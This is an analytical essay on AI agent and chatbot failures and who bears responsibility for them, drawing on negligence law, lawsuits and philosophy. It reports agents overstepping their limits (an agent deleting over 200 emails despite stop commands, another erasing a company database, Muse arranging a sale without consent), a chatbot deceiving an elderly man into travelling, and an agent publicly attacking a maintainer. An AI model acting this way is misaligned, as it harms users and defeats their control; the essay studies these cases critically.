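Agents can make the same kinds of mistake as chatbots and then act on them. In late September 2026, days after Meta launched its Muse agent, Toronto technology reviewer Matt Robb put it in charge of selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, reports that Muse agreed to an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without telling him. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was not there.

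Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote a few days later that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority that Robb had already given it. Meta was investigating. Either way, this is hard to call an unimagined kind of failure. An agent selling a keyboard locally has to arrange a meeting, so a designer who walked through a single sale would have had to decide when the agent could reveal the seller's address.

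Meta had also had a warning from one of its senior researchers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, she told it to suggest messages to delete but to take no action until she approved. It began deleting them anyway and kept going despite her commands to stop. She had to run to her computer to shut it down, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, Wang and colleagues report. OpenClaw was not Meta's product, but it showed the same problem of an agent going beyond its instructions.

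More reports about Muse followed in November. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees worried that the agent was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that one employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse also posted bank balances, and that Meta called the events isolated incidents.

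A handful of reports isn't enough to establish how often these failures happen, so we can't tell from them whether the failures were isolated. SmarterArticles cites an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. That figure can't be applied directly to Muse, which does different work and may behave differently, but it makes it difficult to treat overstepping as a rare accident.

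A failure by a different OpenClaw agent is a better candidate for a kind nobody had imagined. The volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected the agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Few people would have thought to test for that. Described more generally, though, the agent did more than its user had asked, and Wang and colleagues put the incident in the same category as 260 others.

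How new a failure seems therefore depends on how broadly one describes it. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 types. When they checked a sample of records that their search had passed over, they found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing types. This suggests that completely new kinds of failure are uncommon, although categories this broad can fit many different failures. For example, "the agent goes beyond the request" covers both buying a dozen unwanted eggs and attacking a stranger's reputation, and a test designed for one would not have found the other.

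### What testing before release misses

Companies test chatbots before releasing them. OpenAI's account of its 2025 process lists automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety checks and trials with a small number of users. The safety checks that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, although the company also tested answers about suicide and health. It measured hallucination (the invention of facts) and deception mainly to track progress. A chatbot that misled an ordinary, trusting user could do badly on those measures without delaying the release.

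Test conversations are usually much shorter than the ones that end in serious harm. Jiao and colleagues note that evaluators tend to judge a companion chatbot one reply at a time, but a user can become dependent over several weeks even if no single reply breaks a rule. The 14-year-old Character.AI user whose suicide led to a lawsuit had used the service for ten months. A tester with three weeks before a launch can't reproduce a relationship that long. The best available substitute is to write or simulate long conversations, which requires some idea of how they would go.

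Testers also differ from the people most at risk. OpenAI's hands-on testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's rules thoroughly. A trial with the public reaches a wider range of people, but its results are averages. OpenAI has published that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the same share of users in a 10,000-person trial were in crisis, that would be 15 people. If the new version made all 15 switch from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by 0.15 percentage points, well within chance variation for a trial of that size. Some of the 15 might approve of the new version, since a person with a delusion may welcome a chatbot that confirms it.

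Testing can easily miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the probability of seeing none in n test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the failure occurs in one of every million conversations, the tester needs about three million. Ten thousand would have only a 1% chance of revealing it.

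If a company tests 10,000 conversations and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would allow up to 30,000 failures daily. Companies can do better by concentrating their tests on situations where they expect trouble, such as a user who mentions suicide or asks to meet the chatbot. This works well for measuring how often anticipated kinds of failure occur, but poorly for discovering kinds nobody has imagined, because someone has to think of a situation before testing it.

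Finally, the product people use may no longer be the one the company tested. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of launching it. It often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them, and in April 2025 the combination seems to have caused the trouble. The conditions of use can also change even if the model does not. Yue's agent had behaved properly for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait for her approval apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory as it processed the mail.

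Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have similar limits. Wang and colleagues argue that these tests hold fixed much of what matters in practice, including what the user was told, whether anyone could have stopped the agent, and whether its action could be undone. In one incident they describe, a coding agent running in Cursor deleted the main database of the company PocketOS and all its backups in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task with an access key issued for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete data. A benchmark that scored only the model would not have included that key.

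Incident records can't show how often good benchmark results are misleading. They include only the failures that testing did not prevent, so they will always make testing look worse than it is. A fair comparison would measure how often the same failure occurs in a benchmark and in real conversations. OpenAI's figures from May 2026 do not allow this comparison, because they come from conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations.

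## Does unpredictability excuse the developer?

A company whose chatbot has harmed someone can offer a short argument in its defence:

1. The company could not have predicted what the chatbot wrote.
2. Nobody is responsible for what they could not have predicted.
3. So the company is not responsible.

A developer can almost never predict a particular reply, because the software picks its words partly by chance. Nobody at Meta could have known that its chatbot Billie would give Thongbue Wongbandue a door code. But people can be responsible for particular events they couldn't predict. A driver who runs a red light can't predict whether he will hit anyone, or whom, but he is still responsible if he does.

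The second premise is more plausible if it concerns kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. But if the first premise is also about kinds of harm, it is false of Billie, because anyone at Meta could have asked the character whether it was real and read the answer. The argument seems to work only because "predicted" refers to a single reply in one premise and to a kind of failure in the other.

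### The kind of harm and its exact course

Negligence law draws a similar distinction based on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company in the same position would have expected this general kind of harm. The exact course of events usually doesn't have to be foreseeable.

A well-known example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a tea break and left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning the younger boy. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the judges found for the boy because burns are an obvious risk when a child plays with a paraffin lamp.

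In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, welding on a wharf set the oil alight, and the fire damaged the wharf. The ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire because, on the evidence in that case, they had no reason to know that the oil could burn on water. Other property owners sued over the same fire with different evidence, and in 1966 the court found that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire and that stopping the leak would have been easy. The operators lost this time, because even a remote risk can count against a defendant when it is easy to prevent.

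American courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. Under section 435 of the second Restatement, defendants can't escape liability merely because they could not foresee how the harm would happen or how bad it would be. Section 29 of the third Restatement limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Someone who gives a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots a friend, but not if the child drops the gun on the friend's toe.

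If a developer lets a flirtatious character claim to be real and suggest meetings, the obvious risk is that somebody will believe it and go, and may be stranded, robbed or hurt on the way. Wongbandue's fall fits this description. A lawyer for Meta could describe the harm more narrowly, as an old man tripping while he hurried for a train, which might have happened on any errand. Courts have no formula for choosing between such descriptions, and the outcome often depends on which one they choose.

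### The best case for the defence

The law has traditionally treated a person's free and deliberate act as breaking the link between someone else's earlier mistake and the harm. If a user decides to hurt someone, the user is the obvious person to blame. But an exception applies when the earlier conduct was careless precisely because it created the risk of such an act. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock may be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant.

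OpenAI has defended the suit over Adam Raine's suicide by pointing to his own conduct. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, quoted in ThePrint, complained that the company blamed Adam for breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". This defence is weak when the user is a 16-year-old in crisis, and forbidding a use suggests that the company expected some people to try it. It is weaker still when the chatbot has deceived the user. Wongbandue chose to travel, but he did so because of a false belief that the chatbot had given him.

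A company has a much better excuse when the kind of harm is new. In one case, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code. The maintainer may have been the first person harmed in this way, and it would be hard to blame a developer for not having tested for it. But the excuse lasts only until the case becomes public, because every developer then has reason to expect something similar.

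Hindsight also makes defendants look worse than they were. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who decided in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Among those told that a flood had happened, more than half judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference. Chat transcripts probably make this bias stronger, because a reader who knows the ending can pick out the ominous lines from months of ordinary conversation. Documents written before the harm, such as test results, complaints and internal rules, are better evidence of what a company could have expected.

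### The Florida State University case

On 17 April 2025 Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, shot and killed two people on campus and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) describes months of conversations in which Ikner told ChatGPT about his loneliness and depression and asked about suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of guns and asked how to use them. He also asked when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered that it was busiest between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. on weekdays, and the shooting began shortly before noon.

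Joshi alleges that OpenAI should have realised what these questions meant together, and that ChatGPT never passed the conversations to a human reviewer. Many of the questions would be harmless on their own (a caterer might ask when the union is busy), so her case depends on whether ChatGPT could have connected them. She points out that, days before the attack, it recalled Ikner telling it that he had become a Christian. ChatGPT could evidently carry some facts from one conversation to another, though recognising a plan across conversations is harder.

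In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). When Joshi sued, she had said that "OpenAI knew this would happen" (Fortune, 2026). Both can be right, because OpenAI is referring to one man's plan and Joshi to the likelihood that some user would eventually prepare an attack with ChatGPT's help.

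In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a defendant owes a duty of care when its conduct creates a general zone of risk. The particular injury matters later, when the court considers whether the defendant's conduct caused it. Under this approach, OpenAI's ignorance of Ikner's plan does not by itself settle whether it owed a duty.

The argument about warning is stronger. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with one of the parties. The standard example is a psychotherapist's relationship with a patient who threatens an identifiable person. But Joshi also complains about ChatGPT's own replies, which answered Ikner's questions and, she alleges, encouraged his delusions. OpenAI could win on the duty to warn and still have to defend those replies. A company spokesman denied wrongdoing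 and called the replies "factual responses".

Parts of Joshi's case look weak. She faults OpenAI for failing to design a product without "the possibility to malfunction", but reasonable care doesn't require that. She also cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it a week after the shooting, so it can't have influenced Ikner. She makes a better point when she lists "unpredictable failure modes" among the product's hazards, because a company that knows its product fails in ways it can't predict has a reason to take more care.

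To see what a company would have to do to meet a "should have realised" standard, suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot each week and 50 of them are planning an attack. A very good detector might find 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag one in 10,000 of the other users. That would produce about 50,000 false alarms a week, or more than 1,100 for each attacker it found. Reporting every flagged user to the police would be intolerable. Having a person spend five minutes on each would take about a hundred full-time reviewers, which a company with revenue of $1 billion a quarter (Joshi's figure for OpenAI at the end of 2024) could afford. But the reviewers would be reading the private conversations of many novelists, students and frightened people. Declining to answer certain questions is less intrusive and doesn't require anyone to know who is dangerous.

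Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has replied to another of OpenAI's defences by arguing that the First Amendment does not shield its conduct. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In April another federal judge let a case about a murder and suicide go ahead, but according to Courthouse News that decision was about overlap with a state lawsuit, not foreseeability.

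OpenAI knew more before Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had flagged and banned her account the previous June after she described gun violence, and employees had discussed calling the police but decided against it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss the resulting lawsuits too, and denies having a therapist's duty to warn. In its defence, it cites more than 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). Those numbers are evidence that the safeguards were working, but also that the system had detected a problem many hundreds of times.

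### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have debated a more careful version of the excuse since 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between different actions.
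2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for what it does when it works as specified. The manufacturer answers when it does something else.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
4. Nobody, therefore, has enough control to be responsible for some of the harm it causes.

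Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society would have to face the gap. One example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable even if the manufacturer has done everything correctly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a 2026 paper, applies this reasoning to AI agents. It argues that neither developer nor user can predict what an agent will do, because the agent may make mistakes or follow instructions that a third party has inserted.

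The third premise fits chatbots less well than it fits Matthias's lift. A chatbot's model usually stays fixed between updates, and the developer decides when to update it. The model also typically runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can keep monitoring and correcting it. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt within days of releasing the sycophantic update. The lift's manufacturer has no such control after handing the lift over to the building's owner.

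Releasing a system known to be unpredictable is still a choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, which says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as "a different point", but for chatbots it is central to the question of responsibility. Companies also choose which errors to risk. In another of Matthias's examples, the programmers of a cancer test made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. The designers of a companion chatbot can likewise choose whether it errs towards saying that it is a machine too readily or not readily enough.

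To blame a company for releasing a chatbot that fails unpredictably, we have to show that the release was unreasonable, given what the company knew and what it could have done to make the chatbot safer. Releasing something risky is not always wrong. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs whose rare side effects nobody can predict in a given patient.

Someone can also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Joshi argues that OpenAI similarly made a voluntary promise to protect the public when it adopted a mission to benefit "all of humanity". A mission statement seems weak evidence of such a promise. A law could make acceptance explicit by requiring companies to agree, before selling a product, to pay for certain harms. Agreeing to pay would not make a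 company blameworthy, but an injured person would know whom to ask for compensation.

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), separates blame from a duty to answer for harm. Suppose a lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous to simply drive on. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to demand an explanation, because the driver caused a kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. Other philosophers disagree that a faultless driver is answerable, and Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive. Meta declined to comment when Reuters asked about Wongbandue's death. If Kiener is right, the company owed the family an explanation whether or not anyone there was at fault.

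Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) likewise divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, accountability to the public, and people's active sense of responsibility for preventing harm. A company could close some of these and leave others open, for example by compensating a family fully while refusing to tell the public what went wrong.

### Many hands

A chatbot's reply also depends on the work of many people, each of whom may have contributed only a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. The GPT-4o update, for example, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

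Whether responsibility disappears in such a group depends on how the group makes decisions. The 2025 paper *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* analyses a missile strike that requires a president's order and then two officers turning their keys together. None of the three can guarantee the strike alone. If it doesn't happen, nobody is responsible for that under a test that holds people responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented by themselves.

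When a dangerous product is released, there are often several people who could each have stopped it. A manager at Meta with authority over Billie's instructions could have added a sentence telling the character to say that it was software. OpenAI's leaders could have delayed the update because testers were uneasy about it. Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users among the people responsible for a self-driving car, and he concludes that the problem with AI is too many responsible people, not too few.

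The law avoids some of this difficulty by making an employer liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so an injured person does not have to find out which engineer made the mistake. The problem returns when the developer and the deployer are different companies, because each can blame the other.

### Ways to divide the cost

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A developer rents its model to a deployer, which sells a companion chatbot to widowed people and has 200,000 users. One of the chatbot's characters tells Ruth, who is 79, that he is a real man and will meet her at the bus station. She goes there at night, falls and breaks her hip.

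If responsibility depends on control, most of it falls on the deployer, which wrote the character, and some on the developer, which trained the model. If it depends on knowledge, it falls on whoever knew that the character made such claims. If it depends on profit, the two companies share the cost in proportion to what they earn from the product, but a careful company pays as much as a careless one that earns the same.

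The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) favours placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Here that is probably the deployer, which could have forbidden the character to claim to be human or propose meetings. The developer would have had to retrain a model that other customers use for writing fiction, and Ruth would have had to see through a character designed to be convincing.

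Under fault-based liability, courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947: a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose two of the deployer's users suffer an injury like Ruth's each year, at a cost of $300,000 each. A new instruction would prevent 80% of this harm, or $480,000 a year. It would cost $5,000 in staff time and $100,000 in lost subscriptions, because some users would find the character less appealing. The deployer is negligent if it leaves the instruction out, even if the lost subscriptions count as part of the burden. They probably should not, since some of that income depends on users believing something false.

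After the company adds the instruction, injuries still cost $120,000 a year. Under a fault rule, the injured users bear this loss because the company has taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, at 60 cents per user per year. It can add this to the price, so that all users share the cost of injuries to a few. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for further improvements and to consider whether some characters are worth offering.

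The main objection to strict liability is that a company would pay for the harm its chatbot does without being paid for all the good. If the chatbot also keeps some lonely users out of hospital, the company earns nothing extra for that, and it might respond by refusing to serve people over 75. Plaintiffs would also still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, and Benjamin Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), expects negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots to depend largely on causation. Product liability law, with its tests for a defective design, falls somewhere between strict liability and negligence.

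The versions in the table differ in who knew beforehand that the character claimed to be real and proposed meetings. In the last version, neither company knew, but Ruth understood she was talking to software and went to the station out of curiosity.

| Rule | Nobody knew | Only the developer knew | Only the deployer knew | Ruth knew it was software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Mostly deployer | Mostly deployer | Mostly deployer | Deployer and Ruth |
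| Knowledge | Nobody | Developer | Deployer | Ruth |
| Profit | Both companies | Both companies | Both companies | Both companies |
| Cheapest preventer | Whoever could have tested most cheaply | Developer, by sending a warning | Deployer | Ruth |
| Fault | Nobody, unless reasonable tests would have found the problem | Developer | Deployer | Probably Ruth |
| Strict liability | Deployer, perhaps developer | Deployer, perhaps developer | Deployer, perhaps developer | Deployer, perhaps with a reduction for Ruth's own conduct |

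The rules mostly give the same result when only the deployer knew of the problem, but different results when the developer had found it in testing and told nobody. In that case, the deployer still controlled the character and collected the subscription fees, but a single email from the developer might have prevented the injury.

They disagree most when nobody knew. A rule based only on knowledge would then excuse both companies and reward them for not testing. It would also penalise monitoring. OpenAI is in a more awkward position over Tumbler Ridge than over Florida partly because its systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account and its staff discussed it. Under negligence law, what a company should have known counts as well as what it did know, which reduces this problem. A deployer that sells a romantic character to widowed people and never checks whether the character claims to be real can't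 use its ignorance as a defence.

Ruth knew the character was software, so the chatbot no longer deceived her and her trip was much more her own decision. But people can forget what they know. If Ruth has early dementia, she may understand one day that the character is software and believe a few days later that he is waiting for her at the bus station.

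## Who counts as vulnerable, and what a company must know about it

Most people would call Ruth vulnerable once dementia makes her forget that the man at the bus station is software. "Vulnerable" can mean easier to mislead than other people, or more badly hurt by the same mistake. Thongbue Wongbandue was probably vulnerable in both ways. His confusion made Billie's assurances easier to believe, and a fall is far more likely to kill a man of 76 than a man of 30. Consumer law deals mostly with people who are easily misled, while injury law deals mostly with people who are easily hurt.

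### Three accounts of vulnerability

Consider three users of a companion chatbot. A healthy 72-year-old man lost his wife two months ago. A 35-year-old woman is in a manic episode, which is usually part of bipolar disorder. During these episodes, people have abnormally high energy and confidence, sleep little, and may spend recklessly. A 68-year-old man has mild cognitive impairment, a measurable loss of memory or reasoning that isn't severe enough to stop him from running his daily life.

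The traditional account defines vulnerable people as members of certain groups, such as children, the very old, or people with dementia or a mental illness. This definition works well for the man with cognitive impairment if a doctor has diagnosed him, but Wongbandue had not been diagnosed and his appointment was three months away. The woman counts as vulnerable even in the years when she is well, but not if this is her first episode. The widower counts only if being over 70 is enough, and that would include millions of people who manage their own affairs well.

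On a second account, vulnerability is a situation that a person passes through, such as grief, isolation or debt. The widower counts as vulnerable while his evenings are empty, but not once he recovers. The account also fits the woman, because mania passes. The other man's condition lasts, though it matters more when he is tired or alone. However, these situations have no clear beginning or end, and people in them may not recognise them. The widower might mention his wife in his first message, but the woman probably feels better than she has in years and would tell the chatbot so.

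*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) argues that everyone is vulnerable in digital markets because sellers have data about their customers, have a relationship with them and control the design of the marketplace. The paper is about commerce in general, but the idea fits chatbots well because they adapt each reply to what the user has typed. A chatbot could learn that the widower is loneliest after ten at night, match the woman's excitement message for message, or repeat a false claim every morning to a man who has forgotten yesterday's warning.

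This third account explains how a product can harm people who belong to no recognised group, but it doesn't help a company decide who needs the most protection. Flattery that leaves most users slightly too pleased with a business plan could lead the woman to spend her savings on one. The universal account seems most useful for deciding how a product should treat everybody by default. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) use it this way in *Digital Fairness Act*. They want the EU to ban manipulative design for users of all ages and to make companies prove that their designs do not exploit vulnerability.

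A case like the woman's has already reached court. A man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, expects companies in such cases to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of the illness rather than its cause (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026, *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*). That argument might defeat a claim that the product made someone ill. But if people who are becoming ill tend to use a chatbot heavily, its maker has more reason to expect them among its users.

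### The ordinary member of the group

Consumer law usually considers how a practice would affect a typical person, so a case can depend on who counts as typical. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) takes the perspective of a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances". When a company targets a specific audience, "such as children, the elderly, or the terminally ill", the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable, or "ordinary", member of that group. Dying patients, for example, might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. But a company is not liable for every misreading, so a baker may sell Danish pastry even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark.

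A company that sells a companion to widowed people would have to consider the ordinary widowed person. Meta could argue that Billie was open to adults generally, so the ordinary adult is the right standard. The FTC's summary of its test is a little broader, because it covers a practice that "affects or is directed primarily to a particular group". The statement also dates from a time when advertisers addressed thousands of people with the same words, whereas Billie wrote its replies for one man, who had told it about his stroke.

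The EU rule is in Article 5(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005). It applies when three conditions hold:

1. The practice is likely to distort materially the economic behaviour of a "clearly identifiable group of consumers", and only that group.
2. Its members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity".
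3. The trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this.

Courts then assess the practice from the perspective of "the average member of that group". A consumer has to meet all of the conditions (Ondrejova, 2025). The woman and the man with cognitive impairment could meet the second. Grief is neither an infirmity nor credulity, so the widower would not meet it unless a court counted his age.

British law is now broader. Section 247 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, in force since April 2025, keeps the foreseeability condition but does not require the group to be clearly identifiable. It also adds "the circumstances they are in" to age, health and credulity in an open-ended list of causes of vulnerability, so a grieving man can qualify.

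The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the EU directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal's new test includes a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The widower would have to show that his grief was that severe. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". A user of a free chatbot, like Wongbandue, could therefore have made one without buying anything. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The EU's AI Act separately bans some systems that exploit vulnerabilities.

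The European and British tests depend on what a company should expect of a group, so they can be met even if the company does not know that a particular customer is ill.

### Taking the victim as found

Under the eggshell skull rule in injury law, a wrongdoer is liable for the full harm to a victim, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned an English worker's lip and set off a cancer in tissue that was already precancerous, and he died three years later. His employer had to pay for the death, although most people would have suffered only a small burn. American courts follow the same rule, and some apply it to mental illness. In *Bartolone v. Jeckovich* (1984), a New York court restored a jury's award to a man whose minor injuries in a car accident had triggered a psychotic breakdown.

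If Meta was careless in letting Billie invite people to visit, it can't reduce the damages it owes by arguing that a fitter man would have got up after the fall. But the rule doesn't help a family prove that Meta was careless. To decide that, a court would consider what the company knew or should have known about the people using its product.

The English case *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951) shows how knowledge of a vulnerability can matter. A council employed a garage worker who it knew had only one good eye, and a chip of metal blinded him in that eye. The House of Lords held that the council should have given him goggles, even if it did not owe them to workers with two good eyes, because the same accident would leave him completely blind.

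In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen laid a long hammer across the pavement to guard a trench, which was enough to warn people who could see it. A blind man tripped over it and lost his hearing. The board did not know of him, but about one Londoner in 500 was blind, and the judges held that the board should have expected blind pedestrians and put up a lightweight fence.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI can hardly say that users who show signs of suicidal planning are too few to take precautions for, especially since it has counted them at one in 670 weekly users. But a fence protects everyone who walks past, so the board did not have to find out who was blind. Some protections for chatbot users also work without identifying who is vulnerable, such as having a character always admit to being software. Others require the company to know something about the user.

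### How well older people detect deceit and AI

Hardly anyone is good at spotting lies. *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* cites an analysis of more than 200 studies in which people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adults over 60 do somewhat worse than young adults, largely because they are worse at reading emotions in faces. A text chatbot has no face, so this disadvantage may not matter much there.

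A tendency to believe people may matter more. Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021), in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, showed young and older adults real-life appeals for help finding a missing relative, some of them made by liars. The older adults were more inclined to believe the appeals, and this was associated with giving more money to the liars. But participants of all ages were highly vulnerable to the fraud.

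Cognitive decline makes people more vulnerable to deception, possibly before anyone notices the decline. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* describes a six-year study of older people who did not have dementia at the start. Those with low awareness of scams were more likely to develop mild cognitive impairment later, even after the researchers adjusted for general mental ability. A rule that covers only people with a diagnosis would not protect them during those years.

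*An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception* tested 76 people with the form of mild cognitive impairment that mainly affects memory. They imagined a partner who could lie to earn money at their expense. They could tell something was wrong, but they tended not to consider deceit or look for information that would confirm it. The comparison group was 55 highly educated young adults, so age or education may explain part of the difference. Wongbandue did ask repeatedly whether Billie was real, but he is not known to have consulted any source other than Billie.

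The evidence on AI-generated material depends on the medium. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025) tested how well 58 adults aged 22 to 38 and 60 aged 54 to 79 could tell human voices from computer voices in spoken sentences. The older group did worse. The researchers also removed the high frequencies that older people tend to stop hearing, but this did not explain the gap. In a second experiment, people who were better at hearing emotion in the rhythm and melody of speech were also better at recognising AI voices. The study recruited online and excluded people who used hearing aids or had a neurological disease, so the gap could well be larger among the people who most need protection.

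Younger listeners also struggle to recognize AI-generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a study in which people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but not their ability to tell the voices apart.

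Older people are much worse than younger people at detecting AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a sensitivity score, d′, of 2.33 for people in their twenties and 0.87 for people in their sixties, where 0 means guessing. Those scores correspond to about 88% and 67% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. But age is partly a stand-in for other factors. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), confidence and exposure to AI statistically accounted for part of the age gap, and the decline with age was steeper on phones than on computers.

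Billie deceived Wongbandue through text, the medium for which the evidence of an age gap is weakest. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of German speakers that found an age gap for AI audio but not for text or images. The participants were aged 18 to 64, so none were Wongbandue's age. In the paper's own experiment with 1,485 American adults, those aged 18 to 26 rated a simulated chatbot as less human-like and less trustworthy than older groups did. Adding a voice made it seem more human to people of all ages. Participants only clicked on prepared questions, so the experiment can't show how any of them would respond to months of affection from a chatbot.

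### What lonely people gain

Despite these findings, some older people benefit from companion products and could lose out if companies excluded them. Marian Banks and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 38 nursing-home residents to weekly visits from a living dog, weekly visits from a robot dog or no visits. After about two months, both groups with visits were less lonely than the group without, and the robot reduced loneliness about as much as the living dog. In a trial with 40 residents in New Zealand, Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) found that sessions with Paro, a robot seal, reduced loneliness compared with the home's ordinary activities.

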